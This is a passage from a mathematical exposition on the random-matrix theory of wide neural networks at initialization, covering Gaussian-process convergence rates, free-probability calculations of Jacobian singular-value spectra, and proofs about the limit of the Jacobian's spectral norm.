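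The Gaussian-process theorem does not settle the third case, because it controls only a fixed number of entries and J now has about n². Errors that are negligible in each entry can add up. For example, an n × n matrix whose entries all equal 1/n has spectral norm 1, even though its entries are smaller than those of a Gaussian weight matrix by a factor of order √n. The hidden layers are also no longer much wider than the input, so (1/n) MᵀM does not approach a multiple of the identity, and the norm depends on depth.

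Real networks have fixed dimensions, but ‖J‖ can still be nearly deterministic when there are many inputs. An MNIST classifier has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and 10 outputs. If its hidden layers are much wider than 784 and its initialization is critical, J is close to a 10 × 784 Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 2/784. Standard inequalities for Gaussian matrices bound the mean of ‖J‖ by √(2/784) × (√784 + √10) ≈ 1.57 and its standard deviation by √(2/784) ≈ 0.05. Two random initializations of this classifier will therefore usually differ by only a few per cent in ‖J‖.

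### How quickly the limit sets in

The covariance A fluctuates by an amount of order n^(−1/2), but the distribution of an output differs from a Gaussian only by order 1/n, because draws of the hidden layers that give the output too much variance nearly offset those that give it too little. For example, in a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons and no biases, the variance A(x, x) has a relative standard deviation of 22%, but the output's kurtosis (its fourth moment divided by its squared variance) is 3.15, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

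Favaro and colleagues proved the 1/n rate for one output, or one of its derivatives, at a single input. They measured the error in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event between the network's distribution and its Gaussian limit. For the output, they also proved a matching lower bound, so no better rate is possible. For several inputs, they obtained only n^(−1/2), in a weaker distance, and conjectured 1/n. They report that Dario Trevisan soon proved 1/n for the outputs in Wasserstein distance, which measures how closely draws from the two distributions can be paired. In *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, Celli and Peccati (2025) then proved 1/n in both total variation and Wasserstein distance for outputs and derivatives at finitely many inputs, assuming the limiting covariance matrices are invertible.

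These bounds apply to a fixed list of inputs, and their constants can grow with the list. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) shows that one such bound is of order √(m/n) for m inputs, under a condition that the paper verifies for polynomial activations. The bound is informative only if each layer has more neurons than the list has inputs. Comparing whole functions avoids this dependence, but the proven rates are slower. Favaro and colleagues obtained n^(−1/8) for smooth activations at any depth, measuring the largest error over a ball of inputs. Wiederhold and colleagues improved the rate to n^(−1/2) on any closed and bounded set of inputs, but only for one hidden layer with a polynomial activation.

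The Gaussian-process limit does not require Gaussian weights. Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the weights with Gaussian ones layer by layer and bound the error of each replacement. With Gaussian biases, a Gaussian first layer and a smooth, bounded activation, they get a convergence rate of n^(−1/2) for weights with a finite third moment. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, gets the same rate for activations with bounded slope, such as ReLU, if the weights have enough finite moments.

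Depth slows convergence. Matthews and colleagues passed ten inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with draws from the limiting process. At equal width, deeper networks were further from the limit. Celli proves that the Gaussian limit still holds if depth grows no faster than (log₂ n)^(1/3), where n is the width. This is about 2.7 for a width of one million. The condition is far from sharp in some cases. For ReLU networks of depth L with Gaussian weights and suitable variances, Celli bounds the error at one input by a multiple of L/n.

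*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) extends the comparison to training. It bounds the distance between a network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian process at any time during gradient descent, and the bound shrinks as a power of the width.

### What happens to the kernel at great depth

Once variances have settled at q* and correlations at c*, the kernel K(x, x′) equals q* when x = x′ and q*c* otherwise. In the ordered phase, c* = 1 and a draw from the process is a random constant, so all inputs are indistinguishable. In the chaotic phase, c* < 1 and a draw is a random constant plus independent noise at each input, so even neighbouring inputs have outputs that are unrelated apart from the shared constant.

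Either kind of collapse makes prediction useless. With m training examples, every entry of k(x) equals q*c*, and the prediction formula reduces to

q*c* (t_1 + … + t_m) / (q*(1 − c*) + m q*c* + σ_ε²).

The prediction no longer depends on the new input x. If c* > 0 and there are many training examples, it is close to the average training target. A chaotic kernel can still fit the training targets when the noise is small, but an ordered kernel cannot.

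In a critical ReLU network, correlations also approach 1, although the gradient keeps its size at every depth. The arc-cosine formula explains how both can be true. For small angles, each layer reduces the angle θ between two inputs by about θ²/3π, so after L layers

1/θ_L ≈ 1/θ_0 + L/(3π).

Angles much smaller than 3π/L (11° at 50 layers) hardly change, while the network compresses all larger ones to roughly 3π/L or less. Two inputs whose initial angle is several times larger than this have nearly uncorrelated gradients. The function therefore keeps its typical slope at each point, but its gradient changes direction so often that the output varies little over longer distances.

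## Computing the whole distribution of singular values

When the input, the layers and the output all have width n, J has n singular values. The layer-by-layer averages give only the mean of their squares, χ^L. Very different spectra can share that mean, so we need the whole distribution. At fixed depth, the fraction of squared singular values below a given level approaches a deterministic number as the width grows. Free probability, a theory of products of large random matrices, lets us calculate that number from the separate spectra of D_l² and W_l W_lᵀ.

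### Free independence

τ(A) denotes the trace of an n × n matrix A divided by n. If A is symmetric, τ(A) is the mean of its eigenvalues and τ(A^k) is the mean of their k-th powers, the k-th moment of its spectrum. The eigenvalues of JJᵀ are the squared singular values of J, so it is enough to find the moments of JJᵀ. The moments of a product are hard to compute because they depend on how the factors' eigenvectors line up as well as on their eigenvalues.

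Two matrices A and B are free if every product that alternates between trace-zero polynomials in A and trace-zero polynomials in B also has trace zero. In this sense, their eigenvectors are in general position relative to each other. Random matrices satisfy this condition only in the limit of infinite n, where mathematicians call it asymptotic freeness.

This rule reduces every mixed moment to moments of A and B alone. For example, τ(ABAB) is the second moment of the product AB. Put a = τ(A) and b = τ(B), write A = a + A° and B = b + B°, and expand. The term τ(A°B°A°B°) vanishes by freeness, as do all the terms with a single centred factor of either kind, which leaves

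τ(ABAB) = a² τ(B²) + b² τ(A²) − a² b².

For independent random numbers, the corresponding moment is E[A²] E[B²], which is larger. For example, let D and D′ be independent diagonal gate matrices with half their entries 1 and half 0. They commute, their product keeps a quarter of the coordinates, and τ(DD′DD′) = 1/4. If we rotate D′ by a random orthogonal matrix O, then D and OD′Oᵀ become free, and the same moment falls to 1/8 + 1/8 − 1/16 = 3/16. In a network, the random weights between consecutive layers of gates supply the rotation.

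Dividing the formula by a²b² gives a useful rule. Let v_A be the variance of the eigenvalues of A divided by their squared mean, and likewise for B and AB. Then

v_AB = v_A + v_B.

Multiplying free matrices multiplies their means and adds their relative variances. Multiplying independent numbers instead multiplies their values of 1 + v, where v is the relative variance, so the relative variance of a long product grows exponentially.

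### The S-transform

The higher moments follow from a function that does for free products what the logarithm does for ordinary ones. Collect the moments m_1, m_2, … of a spectrum in the generating function

M(z) = m_1/z + m_2/z² + m_3/z³ + …

and let z(u) be its inverse, the value of z at which M equals u. The S-transform is

S(u) = (1 + u) / (u z(u)).

If A and B are free, then S_AB(u) = S_A(u) S_B(u). To recover the density ρ of the spectrum at a level λ > 0, evaluate M just above the real axis:

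ρ(λ) = −(1/πλ) Im M(λ + iε), as ε → 0 from above.

In 2017, Pennington and colleagues used this to find the spectrum of J. A trace does not change when the last factor of a product moves to the front, so JJᵀ has the same moments as W_Lᵀ D_L² W_L times the corresponding matrix for the layers below. The same move shows that W_Lᵀ D_L² W_L has the moments of D_L² W_L W_Lᵀ. Removing one layer at a time gives

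S_JJᵀ = the product over all layers of S_D² × S_WWᵀ.

If the pre-activations start at their settled variance q*, every layer contributes the same two factors.

### ReLU with Gaussian weights

Half the diagonal entries of D_l² are 1 and half are 0, so every moment is 1/2. It costs nothing to let the fraction of ones be p, which will cover other activation functions too. Then

M(z) = p/z + p/z² + … = p/(z − 1), z(u) = (u + p)/u, S_D²(u) = (1 + u)/(u + p).

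For a Gaussian weight matrix, the k-th moment of W Wᵀ is σ_w^(2k) times the k-th Catalan number (1, 2, 5, 14, …). The generating function of these numbers satisfies a quadratic equation, which in this notation reads z(u) = σ_w² (1 + u)²/u. Therefore

S_WWᵀ(u) = 1 / (σ_w² (1 + u)).

The factor 1 + u cancels in the product, and one layer contributes 1/(σ_w² (u + p)). For L layers, solving the definition of S for z gives

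z = ((1 + u)/u) σ_w^(2L) (u + p)^L.

At critical initialization σ_w² = 2 and p = 1/2, so u = M(z) is a root of the polynomial equation

u z = (1 + u)(1 + 2u)^L.

It has L + 1 roots, and the right one behaves like 1/z when z is large.

With one layer the equation is quadratic, 2u² + (3 − z)u + 1 = 0, and the density is

ρ(λ) = √(8 − (λ − 3)²) / (4πλ), for λ between 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.17 and 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.83.

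This accounts for half of the squared singular values. The other half are zero, one for each closed gate. Letting z go to zero in the general equation gives u = −1/2, so half are zero at every depth. The first layer of gates leaves a subspace of about n/2 dimensions, the next weights rotate it into general position, and keeping n/2 of its coordinates then loses no more dimensions. The nonzero half have mean 2 because the overall mean is 1.

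The variance follows from expanding z(u) for small u. In general, the first two terms are m_1/u + m_2/m_1, and here they are 1/u + (1 + 2L). The mean is therefore 1, the second moment is 1 + 2L, and the variance is 2L. The additive rule gives the same answer, since the gates and the weights each have a relative variance of 1 in every layer.

### Other activations and orthogonal weights

A linear network has p = 1, and its equation is u z = (1 + u)^(L+1). The moments are the Fuss–Catalan numbers, which for two layers begin 1, 3, 12. *Genus expansion for non-linear random matrix ensembles with applications to neural networks* (2024) shows that the moments for nonlinear networks come from the same recursion, with coefficients that depend on the activation function. This result holds for independent weights from any symmetric distribution with finite moments. It also holds if most of the weights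 are zero, as long as the average number of nonzero weights per neuron grows with the width.

Hard tanh equals its input between −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range. Its slopes are zeros and ones like those of ReLU, but the fraction of ones is

p = P(|√q* x| < 1), with x a standard Gaussian,

and it approaches 1 as q* shrinks. All the formulas above still apply, with σ_w² = 1/p at critical initialization.

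Orthogonal initialization draws W_l as σ_w times a uniformly random orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix stretches every vector by the same factor, so WWᵀ = σ_w² I and S_WWᵀ = 1/σ_w². Only the slopes now spread the spectrum, and the polynomial equation becomes

u z (1 + u)^(L−1) = σ_w^(2L) (u + p)^L.

For smooth activation functions, the slopes take a continuous range of values, and their generating function may be hard to invert. In 2018, Pennington and colleagues derived an equation that avoids the inversion. They solved it numerically by starting far from the real axis, where M(z) is close to m_1/z, and following the root in small steps down to the axis. They also showed that, at critical initialization, the variance of the Jacobian's squared singular values for any activation function is L times the sum of the relative variances of the squared slopes and of the squared singular values of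 W. The latter is 1 for Gaussian weights and 0 for orthogonal ones.

| Activation | Critical σ_w² | Variance, Gaussian weights | Variance, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | L | 0 |
| ReLU | 2 | 2L | L |
| Hard tanh | 1/p | L/p | L(1 − p)/p |
| Error function, erf(√π h/2) | √(1 + πq*) | L r | L(r − 1) |

In the last row r = (1 + πq*)/√(1 + 2πq*), which approaches 1 as q* goes to zero.

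### Why χ = 1 does not keep the spectrum narrow

The condition χ = 1 does not limit the spread of the squared singular values around their mean, and each layer adds to that spread. With Gaussian weights, the variance is at least L for any activation function, because the weights alone contribute 1 per layer. The upper end of the spectrum also increases with depth.

Most of the singular values collapse towards zero. Hanin and Nica describe a result of Tucci for deep linear Gaussian networks, in the limit where width goes to infinity before depth. In this limit, the L-th roots of the singular values are distributed between 0 and 1 with density 2x. Half of these roots are below 1/√2, so the median squared singular value is roughly 2^(−L). At 20 layers, the mean squared singular value is still 1, while the median is about one millionth. A small fraction of large values keeps the mean at 1, and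 an error vector that points in a typical singular direction shrinks almost to zero.

Orthogonal weights help only if the activation function gives most neurons nearly the same slope. ReLU fails this condition because half its neurons have zero slope, whatever the variance of the pre-activations. Hard tanh can meet it, because moving along the critical curve towards (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0) makes the pre-activation variance q* small and leaves few neurons in the flat part. At 100 layers with orthogonal weights, the variance of the spectrum is 46 for q* = 1, 4.8 for q* = 1/4 and 0.27 for q* = 1/9. With Gaussian weights, the same changes in q* reduce it only from 146 to 105 and then to 100.

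Counting neurons explains the last orthogonal case. At q* = 1/9, about 0.27% of the neurons in each layer are in the flat part, or 0.27n over 100 layers. An input perturbation that does not change the input to any of these neurons satisfies 0.27n linear equations, so such perturbations form a subspace of at least 0.73n dimensions. On that subspace the network acts as a product of scaled rotations, and no other direction can be stretched further because no slope exceeds 1. At least 73% of the singular values are therefore equal to σ_w^100 ≈ 1.14.

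For a fixed depth, we can make the variance as small as we like by reducing q*, but for a fixed q* it grows in proportion to L. If q* shrinks with depth so that the variance stays at a constant σ_0², the whole spectrum converges as L grows. Pennington and colleagues found two possible limits among common activation functions. Hard tanh and a ReLU shifted so that its kink lies away from zero have the first limit, S(u) = exp(−σ_0² u/(1 + u)). For σ_0² = 1/4, three quarters of the singular values equal 1.13 and the rest lie below 0.83. The error function and a smoothed ReLU have the second limit, S(u) = exp(−σ_0² u), and for the same σ_0² their singular values spread continuously from 0.57 to 1.56. Both limits require orthogonal weights, because any spread in the singular values of W accumulates with depth, and no activation function with slope 1 at the origin can offset it.

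### Comparison with simulated networks

Both papers by Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli compare these predictions with random networks of width 1,000. The first plots the singular values of linear networks with Gaussian weights and of ReLU and hard-tanh networks with orthogonal weights, at several depths. The simulated densities lie almost exactly on the theoretical curves. Deep linear Gaussian and orthogonal ReLU networks have spectra of similar shape, with a peak at zero and a long tail, while the spectra of orthogonal hard-tanh networks stay much more compact.

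The second paper adds the error function and goes up to 128 layers, where the hard-tanh and error-function spectra also begin to spread if σ_w² stays fixed. It also tests the two limiting shapes, with σ_0² = 1/4. The spectra for hard tanh and the shifted ReLU approach their limiting shapes at similar rates. The error function's spectrum converges much more slowly, and Pennington and colleagues had to solve the equation for depths of up to 8,192 to show it getting close to its limit.

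The agreement is good evidence that the calculation is accurate for the bulk of the spectrum, because the slopes in the simulated networks came from the actual weights, so the simulations included all the dependence that the calculation ignores. It is only weak evidence about the largest singular value, since moving one value in 1,000 would hardly change the plot.

### The missing step and its proofs

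The S-transforms multiply only if the matrices are free. For Gaussian weights, the theorems available in 2017 established freeness only for diagonal matrices that are independent of the weights. But in a network, D_l depends on W_l, so the first derivation assumed freeness without proof.

Pastur (2020), in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out this gap and closed it for Gaussian weights. The proof adds one layer at a time. Given the layers below, it replaces the pre-activations inside D_l with fresh Gaussians of the same variance, independent of W_l, and shows that this does not change the limiting spectrum. The older theorems then apply to the modified matrix. Pastur also bounded the fluctuations of the spectrum tightly enough to prove that it converges with probability 1, so the histogram from a single wide network approaches the predicted curve. The theorem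 requires the activation function and its slope to be bounded. Tanh and hard tanh meet this condition, but ReLU does not.

In a companion paper, Pastur and Slavin (2020) extended the result to independent weights from any distribution with mean zero and a finite fourth moment. The limit depends on the weights only through their variance. They also outlined an extension to activation functions that grow like a power of their input. This extension assumes that the weights and biases have enough finite moments, and the number needed may increase with depth. In their simulations of two-layer networks of width 1,000, the histogram from one draw, the average over many draws and the theoretical curve agreed closely. Results for deeper networks fluctuated more, especially near the upper end of the spectrum.

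Neither proof covers orthogonal weights, whose entries are not independent. Collins and Hayase (2021) treated that case in *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron*. Their argument uses a random rotation U that fixes the vector x_{l−1} and uniformly rotates the n − 1 directions perpendicular to it. Replacing W_l with W_l U leaves the forward pass and all the slopes unchanged, because W_l U x_{l−1} = W_l x_{l−1}. It also leaves the distribution of W_l unchanged, because a uniformly random orthogonal matrix remains uniform after any independent rotation. We can therefore treat W_l as if it contained a fresh rotation, independent of the slopes, in every direction except that of x_{l−1}.

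To finish the proof, Collins and Hayase showed that the remaining direction does not matter in the limit. Removing it from a product of k matrices changes the normalised trace by at most a constant times n^(−1/k). This bound is crude, but for every k it goes to zero as n grows, which is enough to determine all the moments. The proof omits biases for simplicity and covers ReLU, hard tanh, tanh and several other activation functions. The theory of tensor programs gives a separate proof of freeness for Gaussian weights.

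These theorems hold at fixed depth, so Combette and colleagues, who use freeness to analyse critical networks, let the width go to infinity before the depth. The theorems also concern traces, which a single direction hardly affects, so freeness alone does not determine how ‖J‖ behaves.

### An exact equality for ReLU

For ReLU networks of any width and depth, Hanin and Nica proved the stronger result that JᵀJ has exactly the same distribution as it would if each gate were a fair coin flip, independent of the other gates and of the weights. The result requires weight and bias distributions, such as Gaussians, that are symmetric about zero and give no single value positive probability.

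The proof multiplies a neuron's incoming weights w and bias b by a random sign r, giving v = rw and c = rb. By symmetry, (v, c) has the same distribution as (w, b) and is independent of r. The neuron's gate is open if w·x + b = r(v·x + c) is positive. Given v, c and the input x, this depends only on r, so the gate is open with probability 1/2, independently of v.

We can therefore write D_l W_l = D_l R_l V_l, where V_l is a weight matrix independent of the gates and R_l is a diagonal matrix of signs. R_l depends on the gates and V_l, but it does not affect the distribution of JᵀJ. In the next layer, it flips the signs of some columns of V_{l+1}, which does not change that matrix's distribution. In the last layer, it only changes the signs of the outputs, which does not affect JᵀJ.

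The argument does not apply to tanh, because the slope of tanh depends on the size of the pre-activation, not its sign. Flipping the signs of the weights therefore changes neither the slopes nor their dependence on the weights.

For critical ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, the equality removes the need for Pastur's replacement step. The gates are independent of the weights, so the classical freeness theorems apply and the polynomial equation above is rigorous. The equality also applies to the largest singular value, because it is a function of JᵀJ. Dadoun and colleagues start from the same product with independent gates when they study its norm.

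## When the spectral norm itself converges

In a ReLU network with Gaussian weights and fixed depth, ‖J‖ converges to a constant as the width grows. This constant is the square root of the spectral edge, the upper end of the limiting distribution of squared singular values. At critical initialization it is close to √(2eL), or about 7.4 for ten layers. Knowing the limiting distribution is not enough to prove that ‖J‖ converges to this value, because a single singular value could lie far above the edge without affecting the distribution, as can happen with other activation functions.

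### Why the spectrum does not determine the norm

Adding 3/n to every entry of the n × n Gaussian matrix G with σ = 1 raises the limit of its norm from 2 to 3 + 1/3. At n = 1,000 this shifts each entry by 0.003, about a tenth of its standard deviation. The added matrix has norm 3 and rank one. Because its rank is one, it can move at most one singular value past any given level, so the histogram of singular values looks the same as before. In general, adding a fixed rank-one matrix of norm θ produces an outlier at θ + 1/θ if θ > 1 and does not change the limiting norm if θ ≤ 1.

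The limiting distribution gives a lower bound on the largest squared singular value in the limit, because a positive fraction of the squared singular values lies just below the edge. The upper bound requires a separate proof that no squared singular value stays beyond the edge. In *The strong convergence phenomenon*, van Handel (2025) describes this upper bound as the main difficulty in such proofs.

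Outliers occur in matrices built from neural networks. *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices* (2021) simulated a kernel matrix for 1,000 random inputs to a layer of 100,000 neurons. One eigenvalue separated from the rest when the activation was proportional to ReLU, and the paper leaves the explanation to future work. The simulation shows that a correct bulk calculation can miss the largest eigenvalue, although the matrix is not a Jacobian.

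### Strong convergence

Free probability computes traces of polynomials in random matrices, where a polynomial is any expression built by adding and multiplying the matrices and their transposes. Strong convergence means the norms of all these polynomials also converge. Since JᵀJ is a polynomial in the weight and slope matrices, strong convergence of those matrices would determine the limit of ‖J‖.

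Haagerup and Thorbjørnsen proved the first such theorem in 2005, for independent complex Gaussian matrices that are self-adjoint (equal to their conjugate transpose). They wanted it for a problem about operator algebras. Schultz extended it to real symmetric Gaussian matrices, and Collins and Male later proved the counterpart for uniformly random orthogonal matrices. *Strong Convergence* (van Handel, 2025) reviews these results and many extensions, including theorems that allow deterministic matrices alongside the random ones.

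We need those extensions because a network's slope matrices D_l are not Gaussian. For ReLU, the sign-flip argument of Hanin and Nica lets us treat the gates as independent of the weights, so we can draw the gates first and regard them as fixed. The same sign flips work for orthogonal weights, since a uniformly random orthogonal matrix stays uniformly random when we change the signs of its rows or columns.

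### The edge for ReLU

In *Randomly initialized autoencoders*, Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues (2026) derived the edge exactly and proved that ‖J‖ converges to the square root of the edge. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, so its input and output have the same dimension. The researchers wanted to know when such a network shrinks all small perturbations, which happens when ‖J‖ < 1.

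The derivation starts from the moments m_k of the limiting distribution of squared singular values. High moments depend mostly on the largest values, so m_k^(1/k) tends to the edge as k grows. Their generating function M(z), the series in powers of 1/z used earlier, therefore converges for z above the edge and diverges for positive z below it. We know M only through its inverse, which the S-transform calculation gave as

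z(u) = (σ_w²/2)^L (1 + u)(1 + 2u)^L / u.

As z comes down from infinity, u = M(z) rises from zero. As long as the slope of z(u) is nonzero, we can invert the function smoothly and continue M to smaller z. But all the moments are nonnegative, and a theorem of Vivanti and Pringsheim says that such a series must have a singularity at the positive end of its range of convergence. The slope of z(u) must therefore vanish at the edge. Setting the derivative of log z(u) to zero gives

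1/(1 + u) + 2L/(1 + 2u) = 1/u, or 2Lu² + 2(L − 1)u − 1 = 0.

This equation has one positive root,

u* = (√(L² + 1) + 1 − L) / (2L).

Substituting it into z(u) gives the limit

‖J‖² → (σ_w²/2)^L · ((√(L² + 1) + 1)/L)^L · (√(L² + 1) + 1 + L)/(√(L² + 1) + 1 − L).

The last fraction simplifies to L + √(L² + 1). For large L, this is close to 2L and the middle factor is close to e, so the squared norm at σ_w² = 2 is about 2eL.

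We can check one layer by hand. About half the gates are open, and the closed ones only contribute rows of zeros. What remains is an n/2 × n Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 2/n; *Transforming Rank* (2026) uses the same reduction to study how layers lose rank. An m × n matrix of standard Gaussians has norm close to √m + √n, so

‖J‖ → √(2/n) (√(n/2) + √n) = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41.

The general formula gives (1 + √2)² for the square, which agrees.

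With orthogonal weights, the same minimization gives ‖J‖² → L^L/(L − 1)^(L−1) at critical initialization for two or more layers. This limit is about eL for large L, so orthogonal weights reduce the norm by a factor of about √2, but it still grows as √L.

| Depth L | Limit of ‖J‖, Gaussian weights | √(2eL) | Limit of ‖J‖, orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 2.33 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.30 | 2.00 |
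| 10 | 7.38 | 7.37 | 5.08 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 16.4 |

At critical initialization, the squared norm grows like L and the norm grows like √L, but the literature is inconsistent on this point. Pennington and colleagues derived the large-depth form in 2017, as χ^L (eL/p + O(1)) for the square of the largest singular value, where p is the fraction of open gates. Dadoun and colleagues cite that equation for a theorem that gives the rate of the norm itself as L(σ_w²/2)^L. The rate for the norm should be √L (σ_w²/2)^(L/2). Under both rates, σ_w² = 2 is the only choice without exponential growth or decay, but the rates differ greatly at other values. At σ_w² = 4 and ten layers, the exact limit of ‖J‖ is 236, while L(σ_w²/2)^L is 10,240.

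### Why no singular value stays beyond the edge

To prove convergence, Berlyand and colleagues first replace the gates with independent coin flips, using Hanin and Nica's equality. They then add one layer at a time. Write the Jacobian of the first l layers as

J_l = D_l W_l J_{l−1}.

Given D_l and J_{l−1}, this is a Gaussian matrix multiplied on each side by a fixed matrix. Paul and Silverstein proved in 2009 that such a product almost surely has no squared singular values outside the support of a deterministic distribution, which depends on the spectra of the two fixed matrices. Those spectra change with n, so the support does too. Berlyand and colleagues use results of Couillet and Hachem to show that the upper end of the support converges to the edge.

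The induction works because neither fixed matrix has outliers. The entries of D_l are zeros and ones, and J_{l−1} has no outliers by the previous step. If J_{l−1} had a singular value far beyond its bulk, J_l could have one too.

Hanin and Nica's equality is between distributions at each width separately, which is enough to transfer convergence in probability. Almost sure convergence concerns a whole sequence of networks of growing width, so it also requires that the probabilities of deviating from the limit by a fixed amount have a finite sum over n. They do, because with Gaussian weights and independent gates these probabilities fall exponentially in n.

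Theorem 1.1 of the paper gives the growth rate with depth, where the width goes to infinity first:

(1/L) log ‖J‖ → ½ log(σ_w²/2).

It holds almost surely for any fixed input. The factor of order L disappears because its logarithm grows more slowly than L, but the factor still matters at finite depth. Berlyand and colleagues define a "local edge of chaos" as the weight variance at which the limit of ‖J‖ is exactly 1. By their formula, this variance is 0.34 for one layer, 1.34 for ten and 1.88 for a hundred, and it approaches 2 from below as depth increases. When the weight variance is between this value and 2, the average perturbation shrinks but some perturbations still grow.

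The theorem also allows hidden layers of different widths, as long as they stay proportional to n. Suppose layer l has width c_l n, with c_L = 1, and the weights entering each layer have variance σ_w² divided by the width of the layer below. The edge is then the minimum over u > 0 of

(σ_w²/2)^L · ((1 + u)/u) · (1 + 2u/c_1)(1 + 2u/c_2) ⋯ (1 + 2u/c_L).

The paper prints 2c_l u where this formula has 2u/c_l, but the printed term can't be right for a narrow layer. In a critical two-layer network whose first layer has width n/10, only about half of that layer's neurons are active, so at most about 5% of the singular values of J are nonzero. The squares of all n singular values average 1, so the largest square must be at least about 20. The printed formula gives 6.6 for this square, and the corrected one gives 39. The error does not affect Theorem 1.1, because u* is of order 1/L in both versions.

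### Fluctuations around the limit

The norm of a single Gaussian matrix fluctuates by order n^(−2/3). Outside degenerate cases, van Handel expects the same scale for polynomials in random matrices. He reports that this has been proved only for quadratic polynomials of a standard class of symmetric random matrices, and that the best rate known for polynomials of any degree is n^(−1/2).

In a ReLU network the fluctuations are larger than n^(−2/3), because the number of open gates varies. In the one-layer case, let m be that number. It has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and the norm is close to √(2/n)(√m + √n). Near m = n/2, each additional open gate raises the norm by 1/n, so the varying count contributes a standard deviation of

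(1/n) × (√n/2) = 1/(2√n).

At width 1,000 this is 0.016. If we fix the number of open gates, the usual edge fluctuations of a Gaussian matrix remain, with a standard deviation of about 0.012. As the width grows, the gate count becomes the main source of variation.

In deeper networks the counts in different layers vary independently, and their effects on log ‖J‖ add up. Differentiating the edge formula with respect to the fraction of open gates in each layer gives a relative standard deviation of

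½ √(L/n) / (1 + 2u*).

For ten layers of width 1,000 this is 4.5%, so ‖J‖ is typically within about 0.3 of its limit of 7.38. The deviation still goes to zero as n grows at any fixed depth, but the factor √(L/n) means that a deeper network needs a larger width for the same accuracy.

### When slopes depend on the size of the pre-activation

The sign-flip argument extends to leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, but not to tanh. For other activation functions we have to deal with the dependence of D_l on W_l directly.

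Let e be the unit vector in the direction of x_{l−1}, and split the weight matrix into two parts:

W_l = W_l (I − eeᵀ) + (W_l e) eᵀ.

Only the second part affects the slopes, and the first is independent of them. Replacing W_l e with a fresh Gaussian vector gives a matrix that is independent of D_l and differs from W_l by a matrix of rank one. Doing this in every layer gives a product Ĵ that differs from J by a matrix of rank at most L.

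The slopes in Ĵ are independent of its weights. For activations with bounded, continuous slopes, or slopes of only 0 and 1, the diagonal entries of D_l² have no outliers either, so the layer-by-layer induction applies to Ĵ and its norm converges to the square root of the edge. *The limit of the operator norm for random matrices* (Cheliotis, 2024) gives related single-layer results for matrices whose entries have unequal variances. A change of rank L can move at most L singular values past any given level. So at fixed depth, at most L singular values of J can stay beyond the edge, whatever the activation function, but this does not determine whether any do.

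### One layer

Suppose there are no biases. In the direction e, a single layer's Jacobian D_1 W_1 has a column with entries

σ_w φ′(√q z_i) z_i / √n,

where √q z_i is the pre-activation of neuron i and z_i is a standard Gaussian. The columns in the other directions have the same form, except that an independent Gaussian replaces the second z_i. The squared length of the special column therefore tends to σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)² z²], while the other columns have squared length χ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q z)²].

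For ReLU these are equal, because the slope depends only on the sign of z, which does not affect z². For tanh, the slope is smallest where z² is largest, which makes the special column shorter. In a critical tanh network with q* = 0.5, the special column's squared length is about 0.4, compared with 1 for the other columns.

A short column should not create an outlier, and the exact condition confirms it. Call the special column a, and let B be the contribution of the other columns to JJᵀ, so that JJᵀ = B + aaᵀ. A value λ above the spectrum of B is an eigenvalue of JJᵀ exactly when aᵀ(λI − B)⁻¹a = 1. In the limit this becomes

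E[ t z² / (λ − (1 + u) t) ] = 1, with t = σ_w² φ′(√q z)² and u = M(λ).

If the factor z² were independent of the slope, the left side would equal u/(1 + u), which is below 1, so there would be no outlier. For tanh, the fraction t/(λ − (1 + u)t) is largest where z² is smallest, which lowers the left side further. Therefore, one-layer networks have no outlier with tanh or any other bounded-slope activation whose slope shrinks as the pre-activation moves away from zero.

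An outlier needs the opposite arrangement, with steep slopes where the pre-activation is large. Suppose the slopes are 0 or 1, let p be the fraction of active neurons, and let κ be the average of z² over those neurons. The left side becomes κu/(1 + u). At the edge u = √p, so an outlier appears only if

κ > 1 + 1/√p.

This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold, which statisticians use to decide when a direction of unusually high variance is detectable in a sample covariance matrix. ReLU has κ = 1 and hard tanh has κ < 1, so both are well below it. An activation that is flat within 1.6 standard deviations of zero and has slope 1 outside that range has p = 0.11 and κ = 4.24, just above the threshold of 4.02. Even then, the outlier lies only about 0.05% beyond the rest of the singular values. In a single layer, the dependence between slopes and weights has almost no effect on the norm.

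### Several layers

Depth can amplify the effect, because the direction of the signal is special in every layer. Suppose the variance of the pre-activations has settled at q*, and we perturb the input x_0 along its own direction. This changes the input's length, and so the variance in every later layer. Each layer multiplies the change in variance by η, the slope of the variance recursion calculated earlier. The squared stretch in the direction of x_0 is therefore at least of order η^(2L). The spectral edge is χ^L times a factor that grows only linearly with L. If η² > χ, the squared stretch exceeds the edge for large enough L, and J has an outlier.

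The smooth function φ(h) = √(1 + h²), whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, is an example. Since φ(h)² = 1 + h², the variance recursion without biases is simply

q_l = σ_w² (1 + q_{l−1}).

For σ_w² = 0.9, the variance settles at q* = 9, and η = 0.9. Numerical evaluation gives χ ≈ 0.61, which is less than η² = 0.81. After 20 layers, the largest singular value would be 0.055 if it were at the edge of the bulk, but the network scales the direction of x_0 by a factor of 0.128. The norm is thus more than twice the value at the edge, even though at most 20 singular values lie beyond the edge at any width. Changes to the input's length shrink more slowly with depth than most other changes, which shrink quickly.

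That network is in the ordered phase. At critical initialization, χ = 1 and the variance can settle only if |η| ≤ 1, so η² cannot exceed χ. For tanh, η is below both χ and 1, so η² < χ in both phases. In a critical ReLU network without biases, J x_0 = x_L, so the squared stretch along the input is close to 1, far below 2eL. These arguments do not exclude every outlier, since the most stretched direction may combine the signal directions of several layers. To exclude them all, we would need a version of the one-layer condition with L special directions.

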